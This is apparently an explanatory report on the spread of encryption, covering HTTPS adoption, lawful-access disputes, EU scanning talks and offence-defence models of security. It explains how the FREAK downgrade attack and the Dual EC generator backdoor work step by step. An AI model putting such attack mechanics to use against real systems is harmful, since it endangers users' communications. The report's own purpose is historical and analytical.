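4. In the most common challenge, the program places the token in a file at a prescribed address on the website.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches that address over the internet. Finding the right token there shows that the applicant controls the site.
6. The program sends the public key that the website will use, and Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for it.

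The certificate expires after 90 days. Few people would want to renew it by hand that often, and the program renews it by repeating the request. In January 2019, 2.2% of popular sites using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

The challenge proves only that an applicant controls a name, so a fraudster who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. The check can also fail. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that on some shared hosting services one customer could pass one type of challenge for another customer's domain. Let's Encrypt disabled that type at once and later replaced it. An attacker able to reroute internet traffic might still pass the remaining types for a domain they don't control.

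Before Let's Encrypt, a standard called DANE, published in 2012, offered every server a free way to prove its identity by putting the proof in the internet's directory of names. No major browser supported it, so server owners gained nothing by adopting it, and browser makers had little reason to add support because hardly any servers used it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by persuading IdenTrust, an established authority, to vouch for its certificates, so they worked in nearly every existing browser from the first day. A defence spreads much more easily if it protects its first user immediately than if everybody has to change together.

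Let's Encrypt was cheap to run. The nonprofit behind it spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time staff in May 2019. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates covering 223 million domain names. About 200 hosting companies had integrated it into their systems, and WordPress had used it in 2016 to turn on HTTPS for all the blogs it hosted.

### How much of the web uses HTTPS

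The measured rate of HTTPS use depends heavily on what one counts. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two people who search Google for cats and read the same nine unencrypted pages. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so she loads Google's encrypted page only once, and 10% of her page loads are encrypted. Bob uses a single window and presses "Back" between results, which loads Google again each time, so 50% of his page loads are encrypted.

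Felt and colleagues therefore took usage statistics from Chrome and Firefox, scanned lists of websites to see which offered HTTPS, and examined traffic records from an internet link in Japan. The Chrome data covered billions of page loads, but only 0.7% of Firefox users had agreed to take part. For Chrome on Windows in the United States, HTTPS accounted for 63% of page loads in February 2017. The share rose to 77% if the count included moves within a page, such as clicking through Facebook. HTTPS pages accounted for 76% of the time people spent viewing websites.

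*You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) used an internet provider's traffic records from 2013 to 2016, which cover the years before most of the browser statistics begin.

| What the study counted | Earlier share using HTTPS | Later share using HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data downloaded by a provider's customers | Under 10% in 2013 | 45% in 2016 | *You, the Web and Your Device* |
| Web traffic on a Japanese link | About 20% in January 2014 | About 40% in January 2017 | Felt and colleagues |
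| 100 leading non-Google sites, HTTPS by default | 24% in February 2016 | 44% in February 2017 | Felt and colleagues |
| About a million sites, HTTPS by default | 5% in April 2016 | 10% in February 2017 | Felt and colleagues |
| Firefox page loads worldwide | Under 30% in 2014 | Over 80% at the end of 2024 | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |

Comparing figures from different rows can produce a large but false increase. New America reports that HTTPS rose from 13% of web traffic in 2014 to over half by the end of 2016. But an earlier study cited by Felt and colleagues found that HTTPS accounted for 13.8% of downloaded data and 44.3% of connections in 2014, so New America's 13% may well come from a different measure than its later figure. Still, every series shows a large rise.

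Kerschbaumer and colleagues at Mozilla collected data from more than 140 million Firefox users over four weeks in January and February 2025. HTTPS carried 96.8% of page loads in North America and 95.7% in Europe, but 84.7% in Asia and 80.5% in Africa. The average across ten of the world's least developed countries was 72.2%, and the figure for Sudan was 51.2%. Felt and colleagues had expected poorer countries to lag in 2017 but found no sign of it. India was slightly ahead of Germany then, and the countries that lagged were Japan, South Korea and China. Japan had reached 93.8% by 2025.

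The worldwide Firefox figure for HTTPS reached 80% in about 2020 and has barely moved since, according to *10 Years* (2025), a retrospective by ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt. But the older Firefox series undercounts HTTPS, and some of the remaining unencrypted pages are on private networks, such as a home router's settings page. HTTPS accounted for 95% to 99% of Chrome page visits by 2020 and changed little afterwards, according to Google figures reported in Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web, reports that HTTPS made up 98.6% of human web traffic and 87.8% of bot traffic in 2026.

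### What caused the rise

Kerschbaumer and colleagues attribute the spread of HTTPS to free certificates, search rankings and browser features that require it, but do not say which mattered most. Nobody ran an experiment to separate these causes, though the timing narrows them down somewhat.

French internet providers reported that encrypted traffic rose from 5% in 2012 to 50% in 2015, according to *A Survey of HTTPS Traffic and Services Identification Approaches* (2020). A few large companies can explain the increase, but Let's Encrypt cannot, because it opened to the public only in the last month of that period. In the provider records from *You, the Web and Your Device*, the 20 biggest domains supplied about 85% of all HTTPS data in 2016, and Google and Facebook alone supplied about 65%. Only about 13% of domains used HTTPS at all. Phone apps may also have contributed to the growth, since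 many of them routinely encrypted their traffic.

The Snowden disclosures are the most plausible reason that so many of these companies acted when they did. New America credits the Chinese attacks with prompting Google's early move and the disclosures with forcing its competitors to follow. In April 2016, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, complained that Snowden had sped up commercial encryption by seven years. Pressed for a source, he cited an NSA forecast from three years earlier that this level of encryption was seven years away, as The Intercept reported in *Spy Chief Complains That Edward Snowden Sped Up Spread of Encryption* (2016). Taken literally, that means a level forecast for 2020 had arrived in 2016, four years early. Either figure depends on how good the forecast was. Still, Clapper had access to the agency's own expectations and thought the change was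 large, and he meant this as a criticism of Snowden.

The movement toward encryption by default began before the disclosures. Gmail had made encryption its default three years earlier, and the founders of Let's Encrypt were already working on the project.

Free, automated certificates mattered most for smaller sites. In early 2019 Let's Encrypt supplied certificates to about 35% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular, but its certificates were used in only 3.6% of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. They therefore account directly for little of the doubling in HTTPS page loads between 2016 and 2019. Many of its more popular customers were also already using HTTPS. Of the sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and ended up with Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously used another certificate authority. Most of its customers overall were new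 to HTTPS, however, and Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that added HTTPS.

The 3.6% also understates the effect of automation, because other companies automated HTTPS with other certificates. In 2014, Cloudflare had turned on HTTPS for all the sites it served. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that, as late as April 2018, most page visits used HTTPS because a minority of popular sites did. The big companies raised the share of traffic that was encrypted, while free certificates brought HTTPS to millions of sites with too few visits to affect that share much.

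Browser warnings came too late to explain the first half of the rise. HTTPS already carried most desktop browsing by early 2017, when Chrome and Firefox began warning people about entering passwords and card numbers on unencrypted pages. The warnings may have pushed some of the remaining sites to switch. Browser makers also reserved certain new features for HTTPS, which may have had the same effect, and Felt and colleagues think this decision influenced the leading sites. Google's search engine had also begun favouring HTTPS sites, but Google called this "a very lightweight signal", and none of these studies isolates its effect.

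In 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS on their public websites. This was the only one of these causes in which a government required the defence, and New America reports that federal sites did switch. But the order covered only those sites, which are a small part of what people read online. It could have influenced others by example, though no one has measured this.

### Who set the defaults

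Firefox offers a rare comparison between asking users to protect themselves and protecting them by default. Its optional HTTPS-Only Mode warns users before opening any unencrypted page. Only about two million people ever turned it on, and roughly a third of them turned it off again. A gentler version tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, loads the unencrypted page without a warning. Mozilla made this version the default for all page visits in Firefox 136 in 2025, and HTTPS requests rose by at least 1.5%, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025). The increase was small because so little browsing was still unencrypted, but it required no effort from anyone outside Mozilla.

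The gentler version gives weaker protection, since an attacker who blocks the encrypted connection can force the fallback. Mozilla accepted this because users disliked interruptions more than they feared eavesdroppers. Google has since moved towards the stricter approach. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS. According to Leavitt's *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026*, Google planned to start in April with over a billion people who had chosen extra protection. By then the change would affect few page visits, whereas in 2014 it would have produced warnings on most of the web, and people would have learned to ignore them.

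Encryption spread in large part because a few companies controlled the software and services people used. WhatsApp could protect a billion people with an update because one company wrote the app and ran the service. Apple could do the same for iPhones, and a few hosting companies could switch on HTTPS for millions of customers who had never asked for it. A defence that every person or business has to install separately can't be spread this way. But a company that can turn on protection for everyone can also withdraw it, and a government that wants it withdrawn has to pressure only a few companies.

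### What stayed exposed

HTTPS hides the contents of a web page from the network, but an eavesdropper could still see the name of the site in the opening exchange of a typical connection, and could infer some of what the visitor was doing from the size of the encrypted data. Similarly, a company that delivers end-to-end encrypted messages has to know where to send them, so it can learn who contacts whom and when, even though it can't read them. Such information about a communication, as opposed to its contents, is called metadata.

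HTTPS also did not protect the mail stored on Google's servers, which the company or anyone who broke in could still read.

A secure connection also does not fix flaws in the software at either end. HTTPS does not stop an intruder from exploiting a flaw in a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers, and someone who hacks a phone can read WhatsApp messages as the owner types them.

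## Deliberate weaknesses and lawful access, 2004 to 2026

Many government officials still wanted exceptional access after the US relaxed its encryption export rules in 2000. Exceptional access is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data, and key escrow is one form of it. Critics had warned since the Clipper chip that outsiders would find and use any opening made for the police. Outsiders used several such openings in the two decades after 2000.

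### Export-grade keys in 2015

The 1990s export rules limited public keys as well as ciphers. An exportable browser could use RSA keys of at most 512 bits, so websites offered "export-grade" options for foreign visitors. Many programs still contained those options 15 years after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which worked in four steps:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption. An attacker who controls part of the connection, such as a public Wi-Fi router, alters the request so that it asks for an export-grade key.
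2. The server replies with a 512-bit public key and signs it with its normal long-term key, so the reply looks genuine.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key even though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the short key and uses the result to recover the secret from which the browser and server derive their session keys. The attacker can then read and change the traffic.

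Factoring a 512-bit key took hours, too long for a live connection. But most servers created one export key and reused it until they restarted, which they rarely did, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). An attacker could factor the key once and intercept every vulnerable visitor afterwards. Researchers factored the key of the NSA's website for about $100 and inserted content into its pages, though this gave them no access to the agency's network.

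Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues at the University of Michigan scanned the internet daily and found export-grade keys on more than a third of servers. Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's much wider range of 5.2% to 36.7% of 14 million sites whose certificates browsers trusted. Most of these sites seemed to use content distribution networks, companies such as Akamai that deliver other firms' web pages, so a few companies could fix a large share of them. About two weeks after the disclosure, 10% of servers were still vulnerable, according to LinuxSecurity's *Escalating FREAK Attack Risks*.

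Logjam, disclosed that May, exploited a flaw in the TLS protocol itself. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two machines agree on a large prime number and each sends the other a value computed from that prime and a secret number. An eavesdropper has to work backwards from the value to the secret. Most of that work depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same one. The researchers who found the flaw spent a week on calculations for one 512-bit prime and could then break individual connections in about a minute. A news story reposted by the blog woofclan (2015) said that 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Since about 82% of the vulnerable servers shared a single prime, one week's work exposed roughly 7% of the top million.

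These percentages count servers that an attacker could have targeted, not people harmed. Both attacks also required the attacker to intercept the victim's connection. The US export rules were only part of the cause, because programmers had 15 years to delete the old options. Still, repealing the rules could not remove the code that companies had written to comply with them.

### The Dual EC random-number generator

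Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so programs make them with random-number generators. In 2006 NIST, the US standards institute, approved four generators, including one from the NSA called Dual EC. Dual EC used an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding *n* copies of a point *Q* gives *nQ*, which is easy to compute, but working out *n* from *Q* and *nQ* is infeasible.

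The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator kept a secret number *s*. In each round it computed *sQ* and released most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output. It then computed *sP* and used that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P = dQ*. The output omits only 16 bits of the coordinate, so an eavesdropper can recover *sQ* by trying all 65,536 possibilities. An eavesdropper who knows *d* can then compute *d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP*, whose coordinate is the generator's next secret. This lets them predict every later "random" number, so using a longer key does not help.

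Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, reporting on the Snowden documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency kept *d*. An attacker could use the flaw only against products that relied on Dual EC, and the generator was slow enough that few engineers would choose it on merit. Monteiro's claim that the flaw could have exposed all TLS traffic is therefore too broad.

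Juniper Networks, which made firewalls for businesses and governments, did use it, but with its own value of *Q*. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced that value with another, a change Juniper did not disclose until December 2015. Researchers who later reconstructed the change concluded that the intruder could have decrypted private network traffic passing through the firewalls. By changing a constant, the intruder had turned the suspected American back door into their own. This is better evidence for the critics than FREAK, because a real intruder made the change and customers were exposed for about three years.

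### Wiretap systems in other hands

Some openings are in telephone networks. An ordinary mobile call is encrypted between the phone and the nearest mast, and the phone company can listen to it from there on. Equipment makers build wiretap functions into the switches that route calls so that phone companies can carry out court orders.

In 2004 unknown intruders began using the wiretap functions in Vodafone Greece's switches. Their software made the switches copy the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, to prepaid phones. Vodafone had received the wiretap functions in a routine upgrade but had not bought the management program that would have logged each tap. The spying continued until March 2005, when Ericsson, which made the switches, investigated a fault with text messages and found the software.

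A much larger intrusion became public in the United States in autumn 2024. Hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of several telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service could use the surveillance information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

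In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. This was awkward for the FBI, which had spent a decade warning about such encryption. Its officials recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that a company can undo when it receives a warrant.

The Salt Typhoon hackers got in mainly through badly maintained network equipment and stolen passwords. Campaigners often present the breach as proof that a law requiring wiretap access let the Chinese in, which overstates the law's role. Phone companies would keep call records even without a wiretap law, though the surveillance systems made a successful break-in more valuable. End-to-end encryption would have protected the contents of calls and messages, but not the call records.

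### What investigators lose

Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, warned Congress in 2011 that investigators were "going dark", meaning they could no longer read evidence they had legal authority to collect. James Comey, the FBI's director, took up the phrase after Apple's announcement in 2014. For decades a warrant to the company had been enough to get a suspect's stored messages, but now even suspects who gave no thought to security were protected. In 2015, after WhatsApp deployed end-to-end encryption, Brazilian courts ordered its suspension, until the country's Supreme Court intervened.

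The best-known dispute followed a December 2015 terrorist attack that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one attacker's work iPhone and permission to search it from its owner, the local government agency that employed him. But the phone could erase its data after too many wrong passcodes. In February 2016 the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign a version of its software without that feature, so that the FBI could try every passcode.

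Apple refused, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allowed, that complying would be too burdensome, and that forcing it to write code would violate its right to free speech. The FBI's position had some merit because the phone's owner had consented, the attacker was dead, and the order covered a single device. Apple worried more broadly that the software could work on other phones, and that every police force would then ask for it.

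No appeals court decided the question, because the FBI withdrew after an outside firm found a way into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the bureau had gone to court without thoroughly checking with all its specialists, one of whom knew a contractor that was about 90% of the way to a solution.

The FBI's statistics were also unreliable. The bureau claimed it could not open 7,775 devices in the 2017 financial year, despite having legal authority to search them. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2018 that the real figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The bureau had kept its records in three databases and counted many phones more than once.

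Even 1,000 locked phones could hold evidence in some terrible cases. In 2016 the Manhattan district attorney's office reported that it could not open 423 Apple devices it had seized over two years. But the police may find the same evidence in an online backup, on the victim's phone or in a witness's account, so a locked phone does not necessarily mean a failed prosecution. A count of the cases that failed because of encryption would be more useful, but no agency has published a reliable one. A 2018 survey of US police by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found that their most common difficulty with digital evidence was working out which company held it. Better training could solve much of that problem.

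Child-protection groups object that end-to-end encryption can prevent cases from starting at all, because many sexual abuse cases begin when a company spots an image on its service and reports it. The main US reporting centre, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change that let companies combine related incidents in one report, but the number of separate incidents also fell, to 29.2 million, and the centre attributed some of that to encryption. Reports are a poor measure of abuse or of rescued children, because many are duplicates or lack the information police need. But the FBI's figures omit these lost leads entirely, because they cover only phones that police already hold.

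### How the police adapted

Investigators have turned to tools that exploit flaws in phones. By 2020, more than 2,000 US law enforcement agencies had bought equipment for extracting data from phones, according to Upturn, a research group that wanted tighter limits on its use. The equipment often fails on the newest phones until the companies that make it find another flaw. Relying on flaws also gives governments a reason to keep them secret when telling the manufacturer would protect everybody. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years, and after its hacking tools leaked, other governments' hackers used the flaw in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017.

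Metadata has become more useful as people carry phones everywhere. Monteiro describes a 2010 investigation of a gang that robbed banks in three towns in Arizona and Colorado. A witness had seen a robber using a mobile phone, so the FBI obtained lists of phones that had connected to masts near the robberies and looked for numbers that appeared on every list. This led to a suspect but also gave the FBI records on 149,999 people.

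The police did best against phones sold specially to criminals. In 2020 French investigators put malicious software on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with about 60,000 users. By June 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests worldwide. The FBI secretly ran a similar network, ANOM, with the help of an informant. Each phone sent a hidden copy of every message to a server that the police could access. Criminals used about 12,000 of these phones, and the police announced over 800 arrests when they revealed the operation in June 2021.

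ANOM gave the FBI exceptional access, but only to the messages of people who had bought a phone through a criminal network. Police cannot use this method on a lone offender who uses an ordinary app like WhatsApp. Hacking works better against such a person, but officers have to choose each target and spend money on it. That makes hacking harder to use for mass surveillance, but it is also a serious handicap for a detective with 200 unsolved cases.

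### Keys under doormats, and a reply

In 2015 Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security specialists published *Keys Under Doormats*, the standard technical case against exceptional access. They argued that it would reverse recent improvements such as forward secrecy, which depends on deleting old keys. It would add complexity to systems in which engineers already struggle to find every mistake. Somebody would have to store keys that could unlock a vast amount of data, and those keys would attract criminals and foreign spies. A company that gave access to the US would also face the same demand from China or Russia.

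A case two years earlier had shown the danger of a powerful key. The FBI wanted to monitor one customer of the email provider Lavabit, widely understood to be Snowden, and obtained an order for the company's private TLS keys. The keys would have let the FBI intercept every customer's traffic, and the founder closed the company.

Some cryptographers have since tried to design access that avoids these faults. A 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Stefan Savage, which Monteiro examines in detail, applies only to phones that police have seized. Each phone stores its own unlocking key, so there is no central collection of keys. The police must hold the phone for a set period before the mechanism works, and the manufacturer must authorise access to that phone. The phone then displays a notice so its owner can see what happened. The waiting period makes secret searches harder, and the need to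 seize each phone rules out mass surveillance.

The manufacturer would still need a valuable key to authorise requests. Savage compared it to the keys that companies already use to sign software updates. Green objected that a company signs updates perhaps once a month, whereas police requests would arrive every day. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out that handling so many requests would mean giving more people access to the key. Savage answered that the manufacturer could require several people to approve each use and keep a log. Another researcher, Mayank Varia, suggested handling requests in batches on the same schedule as updates. This would deal with Green's point about frequency, but the police would have to wait.

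A similar scheme by Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, shows how easily a reasonable design can go wrong. The police would scan a code on a locked phone, send it to the manufacturer and receive an unlocking code to type in. The cryptographer Eran Tromer saw a flaw as soon as he heard the scheme presented. A thief could build a fake phone that displayed the code from a stolen phone, then let the police seize the fake. The officers would obtain the stolen phone's unlocking code and type it into the fake, which would transmit it to the thief. Savage outlined possible fixes for this attack but did not build them into a complete protocol.

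Other researchers have designed a protocol for data that companies can already read. In the bank robbery case, it would have kept the phone lists encrypted and revealed only the numbers that appeared on all three. The FBI would have found its suspect without seeing the other records, and the phone company would not have learned whom the FBI was looking for. Such a protocol would improve on current practice without weakening anyone's encryption.

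Nobody has proved that safe exceptional access is impossible. Monteiro argues that its opponents have relied too heavily on security and would have few arguments left if one of these designs worked. Concern for security also doesn't explain positions that many of them already hold. They often recommend government hacking as an alternative to built-in access, though hacking depends on flaws that put other people at risk. Some of their objections to scanning people's own phones would apply even if the scanner were perfectly secure. Monteiro concludes that privacy must have some value beyond protection from thieves and spies, but does not say what it is.

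European judges have left a similar question open. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia could not require messaging companies to keep the ability to decrypt, largely because this would weaken security for all users. If a government had a method that affected only the suspect, it could argue that the ruling did not apply. That is hypothetical for now, because the published designs have not survived large-scale use. Most are also designed for seized phones, so they would not restore wiretaps on encrypted messages.

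### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's iCloud stores backups, photos and other files. Users can switch on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys on their own devices, so Apple cannot read most of the stored data. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the British government had given Apple a "technical capability notice", a secret order to maintain the ability to provide users' data in readable form. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain that February and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases.

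The order soon led to a dispute with Washington. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the British government had issued another order a month earlier, and Monteiro cites accounts that the new order covered only British citizens' data. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to the judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

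On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the argument that confirming this would harm national security. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal did not decide whether the notice was lawful. A hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that judges can already authorise searches of a criminal's home, post or car, and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson added that the notice only required Apple to keep helping as it had for years.

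The comparison with a house search leaves out the effect on everyone else. Apple seems to have complied by removing the option for all its British users, including those who wanted protection from a hacker or a dishonest Apple employee. Anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that people abroad could still switch it on in late November. A careful criminal in Britain could also store files elsewhere. Two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew of an access scheme. They may be right about most criminals, who are often as careless as other customers, but they are probably wrong about the ones the government most wants to catch.

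### The European Union's scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could require companies to search private messages for child sexual abuse, including end-to-end encrypted messages. Companies would have to search those on the user's phone before encryption, a technique called client-side scanning. The phone would compare each image with fingerprints of known abuse images and report a match.

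Apple had announced a system of this kind for photos in 2021 and later abandoned it. Security researchers argued that year that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception on everyone's devices. The list of forbidden images could also grow to include political material, and users would have no easy way to check. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, replies that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. That defence is much weaker for new images and for grooming, where software has to guess. A program that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent images would produce 100,000 false alarms for every billion it scanned.

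By June 2026 the negotiators for the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law, according to leaked documents reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). The negotiators still disagreed about unencrypted services. A temporary law had allowed companies to scan these voluntarily, but it lapsed in April, and some companies kept scanning. In July the EU adopted a replacement that lasts until 3 April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted messages.

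Most of the remaining dispute is over who should be searched. Parliament wants searches limited to specific suspects and approved by a judge. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable described in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In the same talks, Spain's representative said campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, but this argument for scanning has little to do with encrypted messages. The member states' own lawyers consider general searches of private communications unlawful.

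The agreement on encryption then became less certain. On 1 December 2026 the French outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks. The proposal would remove the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported the German Bar Association's warning that this could allow client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a page by a long-time campaigner against the law. Ambassadors from the member states met on 2 December, and the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted messages stay in force until 2028.

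## When a defence can replace a ban: models and comparison cases

The intruders who got around encryption after 2000 exploited short keys, a planted constant and wiretap equipment. There is no sign that any of them tried to search for a full-length key, because there are too many possible keys to try.

### What a longer key costs each side

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine gives a rough price for such a search. It cost under $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. If it had run nonstop for three years before wearing out, each second of searching would have cost about a quarter of a cent, ignoring electricity.

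| Key length | Average search on one machine | Cost of the machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 6 seconds | About 2 cents |
| 56 bits | 4.6 days | About $1,060 |
| 128 bits | 6 × 10^19 years | About $5 × 10^24 |

In general, breaking an *n*-bit key costs *c* × 2^(*n*−1) on average, where *c* is the price of testing one key. A longer key adds little to the user's burden. Going from 56 bits to 128 means storing nine more bytes. AES, the current standard cipher, scrambles each block of data 10 times with a 128-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key, so the user's computer does about 40% more work while the attacker's search becomes 2^128 times as long.

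Even if machine time became a billion times cheaper, searching for a 128-bit key would still cost about $5 quadrillion, around 40 times the world's annual economic output. Users can also offset falling prices by lengthening their keys. If the price of computing halves every two years, adding one bit every two years keeps the attacker's cost constant, so the 72 bits between the old standard and a 128-bit key are enough to offset 144 years of falling prices.

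All of this assumes that the attacker has no mathematical shortcut. In 2015, researchers could cheaply break export-grade 512-bit RSA keys, which are four times as long as a 128-bit cipher key, because factoring methods skip almost all of the possibilities. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in use have no comparable weakness. People trust them because experts have tried to break them for decades and failed.

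AI makes it cheaper to search for mathematical attacks on encryption. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) estimates that a team of half a dozen mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each long-shot idea about factoring. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all would be useless, but checking whether one works is easy. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

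When a cipher fails, as with any flawed program, someone has to supply a replacement and every user has to install it. An eavesdropper can still read any messages they recorded before the switch.

### How extra effort shifts the balance

The offence-defence balance can change when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. People often describe it as a fixed ratio, for instance that an attacker needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this assumes $6 million would beat $2 million, which is often false. A wall along half a border does little good, because an invader can walk round it. If both sides double their budgets, the wall may cover the whole border, and the invader's extra money buys much less than the defender's.

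Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to software. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. Attackers put in effort *A* and defenders effort *D*, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defenders fix whatever they find. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

In a system with 10 flaws, attackers and defenders put equal effort into searching for them. At an effort of 1, the attackers end up with 0.9 flaws that the defenders have missed. That number rises to 2.5 at an effort of 5, then falls to 0.9 at 9 and zero at 10. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so more searching mostly helps the attackers. Once the defenders have found most of the flaws, more searching leaves the attackers with fewer that the defenders have missed.

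The model partly settles an old argument about whether looking for flaws improves security. The security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders were unlikely to find the same flaws as attackers, so their searches did little to reduce the number attackers could use. In the model, this holds when defenders put in little effort, but not when they can search thoroughly, which AI might let them do.

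The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that each finds them in proportion to its effort, and that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that dropping either of the first two assumptions doesn't change the basic pattern. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better, because they fix the flaws the attackers planned to use. Two sides running similar AI models might well find similar flaws, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

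The assumption that no new flaws appear is harder to give up. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that real systems change constantly and that even a security fix can introduce a new flaw.

They also object that the model treats everyone who wants a flaw fixed as one defender with one budget. Google may search its own code exhaustively, but many firms spend very little on security, betting that no attacker will target them. That bet has often been reasonable because skilled attackers were scarce, but it becomes riskier as AI makes each additional attack cheaper.

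Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws. Finding a flaw helps both sides, but rewriting a program to remove flaws is not an offensive act, as Lohn observes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Converting old code to a programming language that prevents common memory errors is one example. Removing flaws lowers *N* in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, which leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit at any given level of effort.

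Some defences never reach the stage at which extra effort helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires missiles at incoming missiles. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of success and the ship fires one at each attacker. On average, two missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 20 get through in an attack of 100. The ratio of spending is the same in both cases, but the ship is much more likely to sink in the larger attack. To reverse the trend, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that defensive drones would do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

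### A worked example of finding and patching

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round, so it leaves out the weeks when a fix exists but people have not installed it. A simple formula, with numbers invented for illustration, can show why those weeks matter.

Consider one flaw in a widely used program. Defenders find it at a rate of *d* per year and attackers at a rate of *a*, which means that each side has a constant chance of finding it on any given day. The chance that the defenders get there first is *d*/(*a*+*d*). The fix then takes *L* years to reach the machines at risk, and the attackers keep searching in the meantime. The chance that they find nothing during that delay is e^(−*aL*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that attackers never get to use the flaw:

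*d*/(*a*+*d*) × e^(−*aL*).

| Situation | *a* | *d* | *L* | Chance the flaw is never usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| AI speeds up both searches tenfold | 10 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Installation also becomes ten times faster | 10 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
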